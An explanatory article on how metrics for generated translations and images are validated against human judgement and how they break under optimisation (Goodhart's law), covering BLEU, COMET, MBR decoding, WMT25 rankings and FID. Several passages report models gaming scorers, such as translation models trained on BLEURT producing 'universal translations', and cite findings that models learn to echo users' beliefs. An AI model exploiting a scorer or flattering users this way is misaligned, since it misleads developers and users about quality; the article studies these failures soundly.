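# Metrics that agree with human judgement of generative models, and what happens when they become targets

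## How agreement with people is measured, and what Goodhart's law says

A generative model produces text, images or speech in response to a request. A metric is a procedure that gives these outputs a score meant to reflect their quality. Developers use metrics because asking people about every output takes too long and costs too much. To decide whether to trust a metric, researchers collect its scores and people's scores for the same outputs and see how closely they match. Once developers select and train models to score well on the metric, the match tends to weaken or break. The general pattern, known as Goodhart's law, is older than generative models.

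Some tasks, such as arithmetic, can be graded without a stand-in for human opinion, because a program can compare the answer with the correct number. But a sentence has many good translations, a news article has many fair summaries, and a request for a poem has no answer key. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, attributes the difficulty of evaluating such outputs to the number of possible outputs, which multiplies with every word the model picks, and to the lack of a single objective measure of an output's value. Evaluators therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they can't measure directly.

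Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues observed in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) that automatic metrics are often the only evidence for a claim that one translation system is better than another, so the metric a research community prefers influences both its research and the resulting products. To test how reliable such claims are, they collected 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems.

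### What researchers ask people

Researchers collect human judgement in three main ways. They may ask raters to score each output on a scale. These ratings are simple to average, though one rater's 70 can be another's 85. They may instead show raters two outputs side by side and ask which is better, which avoids the need for a scale but doesn't record how much better the preferred output is. Or they may have experts mark every error in an output and grade its severity, then compute a score from the marks. In machine translation, the best-known scheme of this kind is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes it as the established standard of truth for the metrics competition at WMT, the field's annual conference.

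Ratings and pairwise choices record what people choose. That can differ from what they would choose on reflection, and both can differ from what serves them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together and picks the shorter, more confident of two replies. They would switch if they were told that it missed an interaction. Perhaps a curt instruction to ring a pharmacist would have helped them more than either reply, though they would have rated it poorly. Having experts mark errors gets closer to what people would choose on reflection, but it costs more and works only where experts agree on what an error is.

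Gehrmann reviews findings that models can learn to give answers that match a user's beliefs instead of true ones, and that training can produce errors that people find harder and harder to detect. A metric that agreed perfectly with people's hurried choices would have the same faults as those choices, and measuring agreement would not reveal them.

### Measures of agreement

Meta-evaluation tests a metric by comparing its scores or rankings with those of people, either on single outputs or on whole systems. For single outputs (the "segment level" in translation research), researchers check whether the metric picks the better of two translations of the same sentence. For whole systems, they average each system's scores over many outputs and check whether the metric ranks the systems in the right order.

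Three measures do most of the work. Write $h_i$ for the human score of item $i$ and $m_i$ for its metric score, with bars for averages; an item may be an output or a system. Pearson correlation measures how close the points $(h_i, m_i)$ lie to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and takes account of the size of differences. Kendall's tau looks only at order. Take every pair of items, count the pairs that people and metric put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$), and divide the difference by the number of pairs among $n$ items:

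$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) defines pairwise accuracy as the proportion of system pairs for which the difference in metric scores and the difference in human scores have the same sign. Without ties, $\tau$ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.

An invented example with four systems shows how the measures behave.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
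| A | 82 | 72 |
| B | 80 | 68 |
| C | 78 | 70 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

People rank the four systems in the order A, B, C, D, and the metric ranks them A, C, B, D. The metric orders five of the six pairs correctly and swaps B and C. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The Pearson correlation, however, looks nearly perfect at 0.997.

Nearly all of that 0.997 comes from D, which is obviously bad. Without D, the Pearson correlation among the three remaining systems falls to 0.50 and tau to 0.33, although the metric is the same. Developers usually have to choose between systems like A, B and C. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found this problem in real evaluations of translation metrics. The usual methods for judging a metric were highly sensitive to which translations were in the test, especially outliers, and often led to falsely confident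 conclusions about the metric.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) points out that Kendall's tau, which counts pairs, gives a trivial preference the same weight as a large one, so small errors that flip two near-identical translations can distort the result. Ties also cause problems, because people often give two outputs the same score, while a metric with many decimal places almost never does. The variant $\tau_b$ adjusts the denominator for ties. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) computes $\tau_b$ separately for each source sentence, across its available translations, and then averages the results.

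For whole systems, the newer measure is soft pairwise accuracy, which takes statistical significance into account. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) explains that the measure runs a permutation test twice on each pair of systems, once with human scores and once with metric scores, to get a p-value for the claim that one system beats the other. The metric gets more credit the closer its p-value is to the human one. In the example, people barely separate B from C. If the human p-value for that pair is 0.4 and the metric's is 0.6, the metric loses 0.2 points instead of a whole point. If the other five p-values match, its score is 5.8/6, or 0.97. WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy as its official measure for systems in 2024, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour*.

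Gehrmann notes that good results at either the system level or the sentence level do not guarantee good results at the other. Averaging over a thousand sentences cancels a metric's random errors, so a metric can rank systems well and still judge poorly which of two sentences is better. Ranking systems well is enough for a leaderboard, but a metric used to pick individual outputs, or to train a model on them, has to judge single sentences well.

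### The ceiling that raters set

Disagreement between people limits how closely any metric can agree with them. Gehrmann reports that the published agreement between raters was 73% in SEAHORSE, a collection of over 100,000 human judgements of summaries. For a yes-or-no question, suppose each rater gives the right answer with probability $q$ and that raters err independently. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which equals 0.73 when $q$ is about 0.84. Under those assumptions, a flawless metric would match a single rater only 84% of the time. Averaging several raters per item raises this limit.

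These assumptions are optimistic, though. Raters who share a blind spot do not make independent errors, and some disagreement is not error, since culture and experience can lead people to very different preferences, as Gehrmann also notes. The average of those preferences may not match any one person's.

Gehrmann also asked two large language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, whether the article supported each summary. The two models agreed 89% of the time, more often than the human raters did. He takes this as a sign that both models respond to similar features of the text. Agreement between two automatic scorers is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

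### From comparisons to scores

Pairwise choices do not come with a number attached to each item. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

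Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between strengths.

The items can be whole systems, which are then ranked by strength, or single outputs. For single outputs, a neural network learns from human comparisons to compute the strength from the request and the reply. This network is called a reward model, and developers use its score to train another model. In both uses, the formula places all items on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it must predict that A beats C more often than either of those results. It therefore cannot represent a population split into thirds, each with a different order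 of preference, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

### Three ways of pressing on a metric

Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects or trains outputs or models for a high score. In the mildest form, a team builds several versions of a system and keeps the one that scores highest. Each choice is small, but a whole field can make such choices with the same metric for years.

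Best-of-$n$ works on single outputs. The developer draws $n$ outputs for the same request, scores them all and keeps the top one:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{i\le n}\; m(x,y_i),\qquad y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $m$ the metric and $\pi_0$ the model's starting distribution over outputs. The model doesn't change, and the pressure grows with $n$. Training goes further by changing the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. It can reach outputs that the starting model would almost never produce, however many samples were drawn.

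To compare pressures of different kinds, researchers measure how far the optimised distribution $\pi$ has moved from the starting one. Their usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, averaged over what the optimised model now produces. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to give two replies equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). For best-of-$n$ it is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for sixteen samples. Trainers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score to keep the model near its starting point. The divergence doesn't show whether the model's answers have become better or worse.

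### The same job in two literatures

Training with a metric makes it a reward function, and Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models were never very different. Both score the quality of generated content, and both aim to match human preference. Metrics tend to be narrower, and people use them to monitor a model, whereas they use reward models to change it. The same scoring model can serve both purposes. Researchers introduced the translation metric BLEURT in 2020, tested it against human judgements at WMT the same year, and by 2021 were assessing it as a reward for training.

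Gehrmann found that the fields that build these scorers rarely cite each other. He took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, about 10,000 citations per field per year, and searched the titles and abstracts of the cited works for keywords such as "metric", "reward" and "judge". Citations from one field to another made up less than 10% of the total. Reward-model papers cited other reward-model papers almost 40% of the time. He warns that the exact figures depend on the keyword method and should be read with caution. A term like "policy" catches irrelevant papers, and the search misses metrics papers that don't use the word "metric" in the title or abstract. The broad separation remained when he varied the number of papers, and the venues that each field cites also suggest it.

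This separation seems to lead researchers to overlook relevant work. One benchmark for reward models asks which of two translations people rated higher, and its creators had tested only large language models on it. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters. On the hard English-to-Chinese cases it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English (59% against 71% from German). The experiment was small and its results were mixed, but a three-year-old metric should at least have been in the comparison. Although the two kinds of scorer are closely related, Gehrmann advises against merging them.

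### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law while writing about money. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law back to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", from a July 1975 conference in Sydney. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his wording as: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

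Goodhart's law came out of central banks' attempts to control inflation by targeting the money supply. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, each country tended to pick the measure of money with the most stable past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, partly because of oil shocks and inflation, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart did not intend a grand theory, and in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data* he called the law "a throwaway line in a speech".

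The best-known version of the law came two decades later, from another field. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, rendered it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about examinations and audit in British universities, phrased it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", the wording quoted in FORRT's glossary entry on research practice, *Goodhart’s Law*. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger. He wrote that a relation between two quantities tends to collapse under pressure, which leaves open two questions that matter in the cases that follow, how much pressure it takes and how fast the relation collapses.

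The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors by their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers, so the scores stopped measuring learning, and the teaching also got worse. Strathern's sentence does not cover this second kind of damage.

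### Testing on one pool, optimising on another

As *Mind Which Bird You Favour* puts it, a meta-evaluation uses a fixed pool of systems. Most systems in such pools were not optimised for the metric under test, and the agreement figure depends on both the metric and the pool. Developers want to know how the metric will behave once outputs are selected, or models trained, to score highly on it, which is where Goodhart's law applies to generative models. Those outputs do not yet exist when the metric is tested.

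We can add a fifth system, E, to the invented table. Its builders used best-of-$n$ with this metric, so E has the highest metric score, 75. People give it 76, below A, B and C, so the metric gets three of the four new pairs wrong. Pairwise accuracy drops from 83% to 60% and tau from 0.67 to 0.20, but Pearson correlation stays at 0.97 because system D is so much worse than the others.

Selecting outputs by a metric can inflate their scores even if no one cheats. Each score reflects partly quality and partly error, so keeping the highest-scoring of many outputs favours those whose errors raised their scores. This is the simplest of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Including optimised systems among those used to test a metric helps, but the test covers only the optimisation done so far, and a later system may optimise harder or exploit a different flaw.

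The organisers of the WMT translation task used automatic metrics to compute their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (August 2025). They warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their own candidate translations. Systems can do this by keeping the candidate that a quality-estimation metric scores highest, or by Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, which keeps the candidate that a metric scores as most similar to the rest. The organisers said that the official ranking would be based on human evaluation and would replace the automatic one.

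## Machine translation: from BLEU to metrics trained on human ratings

Machine translation developers have tuned their systems to score well on automatic metrics for more than two decades. WMT has compared translation systems every year since 2006, and its organisers collect human judgements and automatic scores for the same outputs. For most of that time the usual automatic metric was BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002.

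### How BLEU works

BLEU measures how much a candidate translation overlaps with one or more reference translations by people. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, it computes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_g \min\big(c(g),\,r(g)\big)}{\sum_g c(g)}$$

Here $g$ ranges over the distinct n-grams in the candidate, $c(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the candidate, and $r(g)$ is the maximum number of times it occurs in any single reference. Taking the smaller of $c(g)$ and $r(g)$ is called clipping. If the reference contains "the" twice, a candidate that repeats "the" ten times gets credit for only two of them.

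A very short candidate could still match on every word it contains, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty. With $\ell_c$ for the length of the candidate and $\ell_r$ for the length of the reference, the full formula is:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \ell_c>\ell_r\\ e^{\,1-\ell_r/\ell_c} & \ell_c\le \ell_r\end{cases}$$

Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, but one sentence is enough to show the weakness. An invented example has the reference "the committee will not meet again before the end of March" and two candidates.

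| Candidate | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee is not meeting until the end of March | 7/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| the committee will now meet again before the end of March | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 1 | 0.70 |

The first candidate is a good paraphrase. The second changes one letter, reverses the meaning and scores more than twice as high. If the paraphrase had ended in "until late March", it would have shared no four-word sequence with the reference and its BLEU would have been zero. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to use several references, which would credit more wordings, but researchers mostly use one.

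### The evidence for BLEU and against it

In the first test, BLEU's ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems correlated with the human ranking. Coughlin (2003) then compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations and found that the scores closely paralleled human judgement, even with a single reference, when the datasets stayed constant or the files were large enough. She suggested that this happens because people who must judge without enough context or expertise may fall back on something close to counting matching n-grams. If so, the result is less reassuring, because the agreement comes partly from a weakness that BLEU and the raters share.

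Three years later, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn pointed out that many bad translations get the same score as a decent one. BLEU checks word order only within n-grams, so you can cut a candidate between any two neighbouring words that don't appear together in a reference, and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. A candidate with $k$ words and $b$ matching word pairs allows $(k-b)!$ such orders. Their 18-word example had ten matching pairs and so 40,320 orders, one of which begins "which will he was". For some sentences from a leading system of 2005, the number was above $10^{73}$. This number shrinks as translations get closer to a reference, so the argument against BLEU is strongest when systems are poor.

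BLEU also misranked real systems. In a 2005 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, the Arabic-to-English entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared seven entries and found that the squared correlation between BLEU and human ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) was 0.14 with that entry included and 0.87 without it.

The outlier was not fully automatic. English speakers chose among machine translations of Arabic phrases and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems, most with internal weights tuned to maximise BLEU. BLEU may be fair only between systems that work in similar ways, or the tuning may have inflated the other six scores. The 2005 results can't distinguish between these explanations.

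To test the first explanation, Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a statistical system on 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than that of Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The researchers still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system, and even as a target for tuning until someone proposed a better metric.

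Researchers went on using BLEU for much finer distinctions, and most published papers claimed improvements of one or two BLEU points. When Mathur and colleagues compared 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019, they found that a gain of that size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Of the pairs three to five points apart, people still judged about a quarter to be similar in quality. Outliers also inflated BLEU's correlation with human scores. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58 once the researchers removed two systems far from the rest.

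Training on overlap metrics made the problem worse. In the 2010s researchers began to use BLEU and similar scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. According to Gehrmann, the resulting models produced clumsy text that contained the right words. Metrics that compared meaning instead of words greatly reduced this problem.

### Metrics that learn from ratings

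Trained metrics replace the fixed formula with a neural network. Developers collect translations that people have rated, and adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ until its predictions come close to the ratings. In a typical version they minimise the average squared error:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(m_\theta(s_i,t_i,r_i)-h_i\big)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the source sentence, $t_i$ the translation, $r_i$ the reference and $h_i$ the human rating. The network starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, so it can recognise that "is not meeting until" and "will not meet again before" mean much the same.

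BLEURT, which Google released in 2020, compares the translation with the reference and does not use the source. Human ratings were scarce, so Google first trained it on millions of artificially altered sentences, partly to predict the scores of existing metrics, and only then on ratings from WMT. The translation company Unbabel released COMET the same year. It converts the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, and a small network predicts the rating from these vectors and the differences between them. MetricX, a later Google metric, is trained on errors marked by experts as well as on ordinary ratings. It predicts a penalty, so lower is better, but WMT reports it with a minus sign so that higher is better. Quality-estimation metrics such as CometKiwi need no reference, so a translation system can use them on any new sentence.

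WMT has run a yearly competition for metrics since 2007. Translation teams submit their outputs, metric developers score them without seeing the human judgements, and the organisers compare the scores with those judgements. According to Mathur and colleagues, other metrics have beaten BLEU in every round. In 2025 the competition merged with the one for quality estimation. Entrants could now mark or correct errors in translations as well as score them, and the organisers added challenge sets to the ordinary test data.

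The competition is a demanding test because the translation systems are usually newer than the ratings the metrics learned from. But a trained metric can only learn to penalise errors that raters noticed and that occur often enough in its training data.

### Experts and crowds

Until about 2020, many of the ratings for WMT came from crowd workers, who scored each translation on a scale. Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google tested these ratings in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They had professional translators, who could see the whole document, use the MQM scheme to mark errors in the outputs of top WMT 2020 systems in two language pairs.

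The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowd's, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine translations. Some metrics built on pretrained language models agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Part of the earlier meta-evaluation had therefore compared metrics with less reliable crowd ratings, and a metric could have scored lower for correctly penalizing errors that the crowd had missed.

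Expert marking is slow, so WMT now mostly uses a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a control set all raters scored, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but 0.28 for Japanese, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. Averages over hundreds of passages can still separate systems, but for a single passage in Chinese, one rater's score is a poor predictor of another's.

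### Choosing translations with a metric

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric to choose a system's output. The system first produces many translations of the same sentence by sampling words at random according to its own probabilities. The metric then scores the first candidate against each of the others, as if they were references, and averages the results. It repeats this for every candidate, and the system outputs the one with the highest average:

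$$y^{*}=\arg\max_i\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} m(y_i,y_j)$$

A new sentence has no human reference translation, so each candidate is compared with the other samples instead. A candidate that resembles most of them is probably sound, unless the system often makes the same mistake. The method takes a lot of computation, since a hundred candidates require 9,900 comparisons.

Whether it works depends on the differences that the metric detects. Suppose the source says that a fee will be 15 euros from May, and the system samples three translations:

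- A: "The fee rises to 15 euros in May."
- B: "The fee rises to 50 euros in May."
- C: "From May the fee will be 15 euros."

The scores below are invented.

| | Metric that nearly ignores numbers | Metric that penalises wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| A against C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B against C | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Average for A | 0.930 | 0.700 |
| Average for B | 0.925 | 0.475 |
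| Average for C | 0.895 | 0.675 |

Both metrics select A. But on the first metric, B scores almost as high as A despite its wrong price, and it beats the correct translation C because its wording is closer to A's. Over thousands of sentences, the first metric will select some translations like B.

### What happened when systems optimised neural metrics

In the first large test, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), Freitag and colleagues used MBR decoding with BLEURT. Human evaluators rated the translations significantly better than those from the standard method, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Optimising for BLEURT also exposed a fault in BLEU, which gave the new translations lower scores. A team that trusted BLEU would have rejected a real improvement.

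Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich used the same method in 2022 to look for faults in COMET. They reasoned that if a metric overlooks a type of error, MBR decoding with that metric will let more of those errors through. In translations between English and German, they found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Adding artificial examples of such errors to its training data did not fully remove the problem. A number may be the most important part of a contract or a dosage, but a metric can miss these errors and still agree well with people on average, because most sentences in a test set don't depend on a number.

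MBR decoding can only choose among translations that the system already produces. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan and colleagues optimized harder for the metrics by training translation models directly to raise their scores. When the target was BLEURT, the models came to produce "universal translations", which BLEURT scored highly whatever the source sentence was. The yearly WMT competition could not have revealed this fault, because no ordinary system would submit such text. Yan and colleagues traced it partly to biases in the metric's training data and found that constraints on individual words made the training more robust.

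Most developers who optimise a metric get a somewhat better system, but the score overstates the improvement. Optimising one metric and reporting another does not necessarily fix this. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag compared metric scores with human ratings and found that the metric used for decoding overestimated the quality of the resulting translations, as did other neural metrics. This may be because neural metrics learn from many of the same ratings and often start from similar language models.

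*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal et al., 2025) calls the problem metric interference and shows that it can occur even when nobody optimises a metric directly. Using a metric to filter a system's training data can also distort the system's later scores, including those from related metrics. A held-out evaluator is therefore useful only if its errors differ from those of the metric the developers used.

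### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The 2025 competition included 60 systems, 36 of them from participating teams. The organisers combined five scores into an automatic ranking called AutoRank. Three came from trained metrics (CometKiwi-XL, MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL, a later member of the COMET family) and two from large language models prompted to rate translations.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in AutoRank for all but one language pair, but it placed considerably lower than the best systems in the human evaluation. Human evaluators ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, first overall, and it beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT's high AutoRank position was partly justified, because it was the strongest entry in the category for open models of up to 20 billion parameters, where evaluators put it in the top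 group for ten language pairs. The metrics' error was ranking it above much larger general models.

The scores for English to Egyptian Arabic in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* show where the automatic evaluators disagreed. Lower is better for AutoRank, and higher is better in the other columns.

| System | AutoRank | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX-24 | XCOMET-XL | Rating by Command A | Rating by GPT-4.1 |
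|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 0.658 | −5.7 | 0.388 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| CommandA-WMT | 4.0 | 0.621 | −7.0 | 0.311 | 77.8 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 0.552 | −7.6 | 0.267 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Command A | 8.3 | 0.533 | −8.5 | 0.238 | 75.8 | 80.0 |

The most useful comparison is between the last and second rows. Command A is a general language model, and CommandA-WMT is a version that its developers trained further on preferences between translations and ran with MBR decoding. All three trained metrics scored the adapted version well above the original, but GPT-4.1 rated the original higher. People ranked the original third for this language pair and never ranked the adapted version higher than fifth in any pair, so for Egyptian Arabic the adaptation raised the metric scores and lowered the human ranking. Tuning may not fully explain this, because Egyptian Arabic was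 new to the competition that year and the trained metrics may be less reliable for it.

Combining the five scores doesn't remove a bias that several of them share. The scores also don't agree closely on single paragraphs. For each metric, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems' scores on each paragraph into ten bands. For 24% of the translated paragraphs, two metrics' scores for the same translation were at least six bands apart.

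Human translations, which are used as references, reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, and a metric that rewards closeness to a reference can give a system a lower score for improving on it. In Icelandic, by contrast, people rated the human translation 20 points above the best system, but the two language models gave it one of the lowest average ratings among the human translations they scored. Command A, whose developers had not optimised it for Icelandic, rated the human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

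WMT allows teams to tune their systems to metrics. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine mentioned using quality estimation separately. The organisers' main safeguard is the human ranking. They had also hoped that ratings by language models would be less biased towards systems that re-rank their candidate translations, but some teams had already used the same rating method as a reward in training.

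However, the human evaluation does not cover every system. For each language pair, the organisers select the eight open-category entries that AutoRank places highest, then add the best of the remaining entries to reach about 18. Systems that are not selected keep their AutoRank position as their official result, so tuning to the metrics can still gain a system a place in the human evaluation that would otherwise go to a better one. The organisers also gave participants CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data, to help them filter it. A larger version of CometKiwi was one of the five scores in AutoRank.

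## Image generation: the Fréchet Inception Distance

A translation metric can compare each output with its source or a reference. When a model trained on photographs of dogs generates a new dog, there is no correct picture to compare it with. Image researchers therefore usually test whether thousands of generated images, taken together, resemble thousands of real ones. Their usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A lower FID is better because it means the two sets are more alike by this measure.

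### From images to a distance

FID and its predecessor, the Inception Score, both rely on Inception, a neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet. The Inception Score, from 2016, uses the network's guesses. For each generated image $x$, Inception outputs a probability for every category $y$. The score compares these probabilities with their average over all the generated images:

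$$\text{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

The Inception Score is high if Inception is confident about each image's category and the images are spread evenly over the categories. It runs from 1 to 1,000. The formula doesn't use real images, so a model that repeated one convincing image per category could come close to the maximum.

FID brings in real images. Researchers first run both sets through Inception and keep 2,048 numbers per image, called features, from just before the network makes its guess. For each set, they then compute the mean of every feature and the covariance, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A mean and a covariance define a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

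$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\Sigma$ the covariance, and the subscripts stand for real and generated. $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes:

$$\text{FID}=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

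Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 in generated ones. The distance is 0.5² + 0.2², or 0.29. The first term grows when the generated images differ from real ones on average. The second grows when they vary too much or too little, as they would if a model drew only poodles. Because the differences are squared, a standard deviation of 1.2 would give the same distance as 0.8.

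FID also depends on the number of images used to compute it. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared samples of real images with each other and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per sample and 1.99 with 25,000. Two FIDs are therefore comparable only if they come from samples of the same size. On ImageNet, researchers normally compare 50,000 generated images with the training set, so a model that returned the training set would score zero.

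Since FID describes a set of images, it can't rate a single image, so developers can't use it for ordinary best-of-$n$ selection. It also doesn't measure whether an image fits a prompt, so developers of text-to-image models use other scores for that.

### Different images, same distance

Two sets can differ greatly and still have the same mean and covariance. A coin that lands on −1 or +1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard normal variable. FID's formula therefore gives a distance of zero between them, even though the normal variable is most often near 0, where the coin never lands.

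Chen gives a short proof that for every distribution with any variation, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the original isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with that mean and covariance will do. If it is Gaussian, you can build one by tossing an independent coin for each direction in which the original varies, then stretching and rotating the results to match its covariance. Researchers already knew that FID can't tell such distributions apart, and several had published examples.

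The FID can also miss differences in distribution when the features come from real images. Chen took the features of 2,500 photographs and built an artificial batch of features that had exactly the same mean and covariance but formed two clusters. The FID was 0.003 between the photographs and the artificial batch, and 19.5 between the photographs and 2,500 other photographs.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common alternative, also compares third-order statistics of the features, such as skewness. It still can't distinguish the coin from the normal variable, because both are symmetric. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal variable.

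This flaw matters in practice only if generators produce outputs that FID misjudges. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce two neat clusters with exactly the right covariance, so FID could still rank ordinary generators much as people do.

### Agreement with people

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) tested this by asking crowd workers to tell generated images from real ones. To qualify, each worker had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and at least 65% of the fake ones. In the main version of the test, 30 workers per model each judged 50 real and 50 generated images, with no time limit. The score is the percentage they got wrong, so 50% means they did no better than chance.

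The researchers compared these scores with FID for six face generators, trained on two collections of photographs called CelebA and FFHQ.

| Generator | Photographs | Wrong judgements | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | CelebA | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN | FFHQ | 19.0% | 4.4 |
| BEGAN | CelebA | 10.0% | 67.7 |
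| WGAN-GP | CelebA | 3.8% | 43.6 |

The Spearman correlation (the Pearson correlation of the ranks) between human scores and FID was −0.029, which indicates almost no relation. Perfect agreement would give −1, because a good generator has a high human score and a low FID.

That correlation is weaker evidence against FID than it looks, because it depends heavily on the first row. Among the other five generators, the correlation is −0.80. The first row's FID of 131.7 is also suspicious, because that generator had the second-best KID of the four trained on CelebA, and KID uses the same kind of features. Neither correlation is precise, since they come from only five or six generators from two collections.

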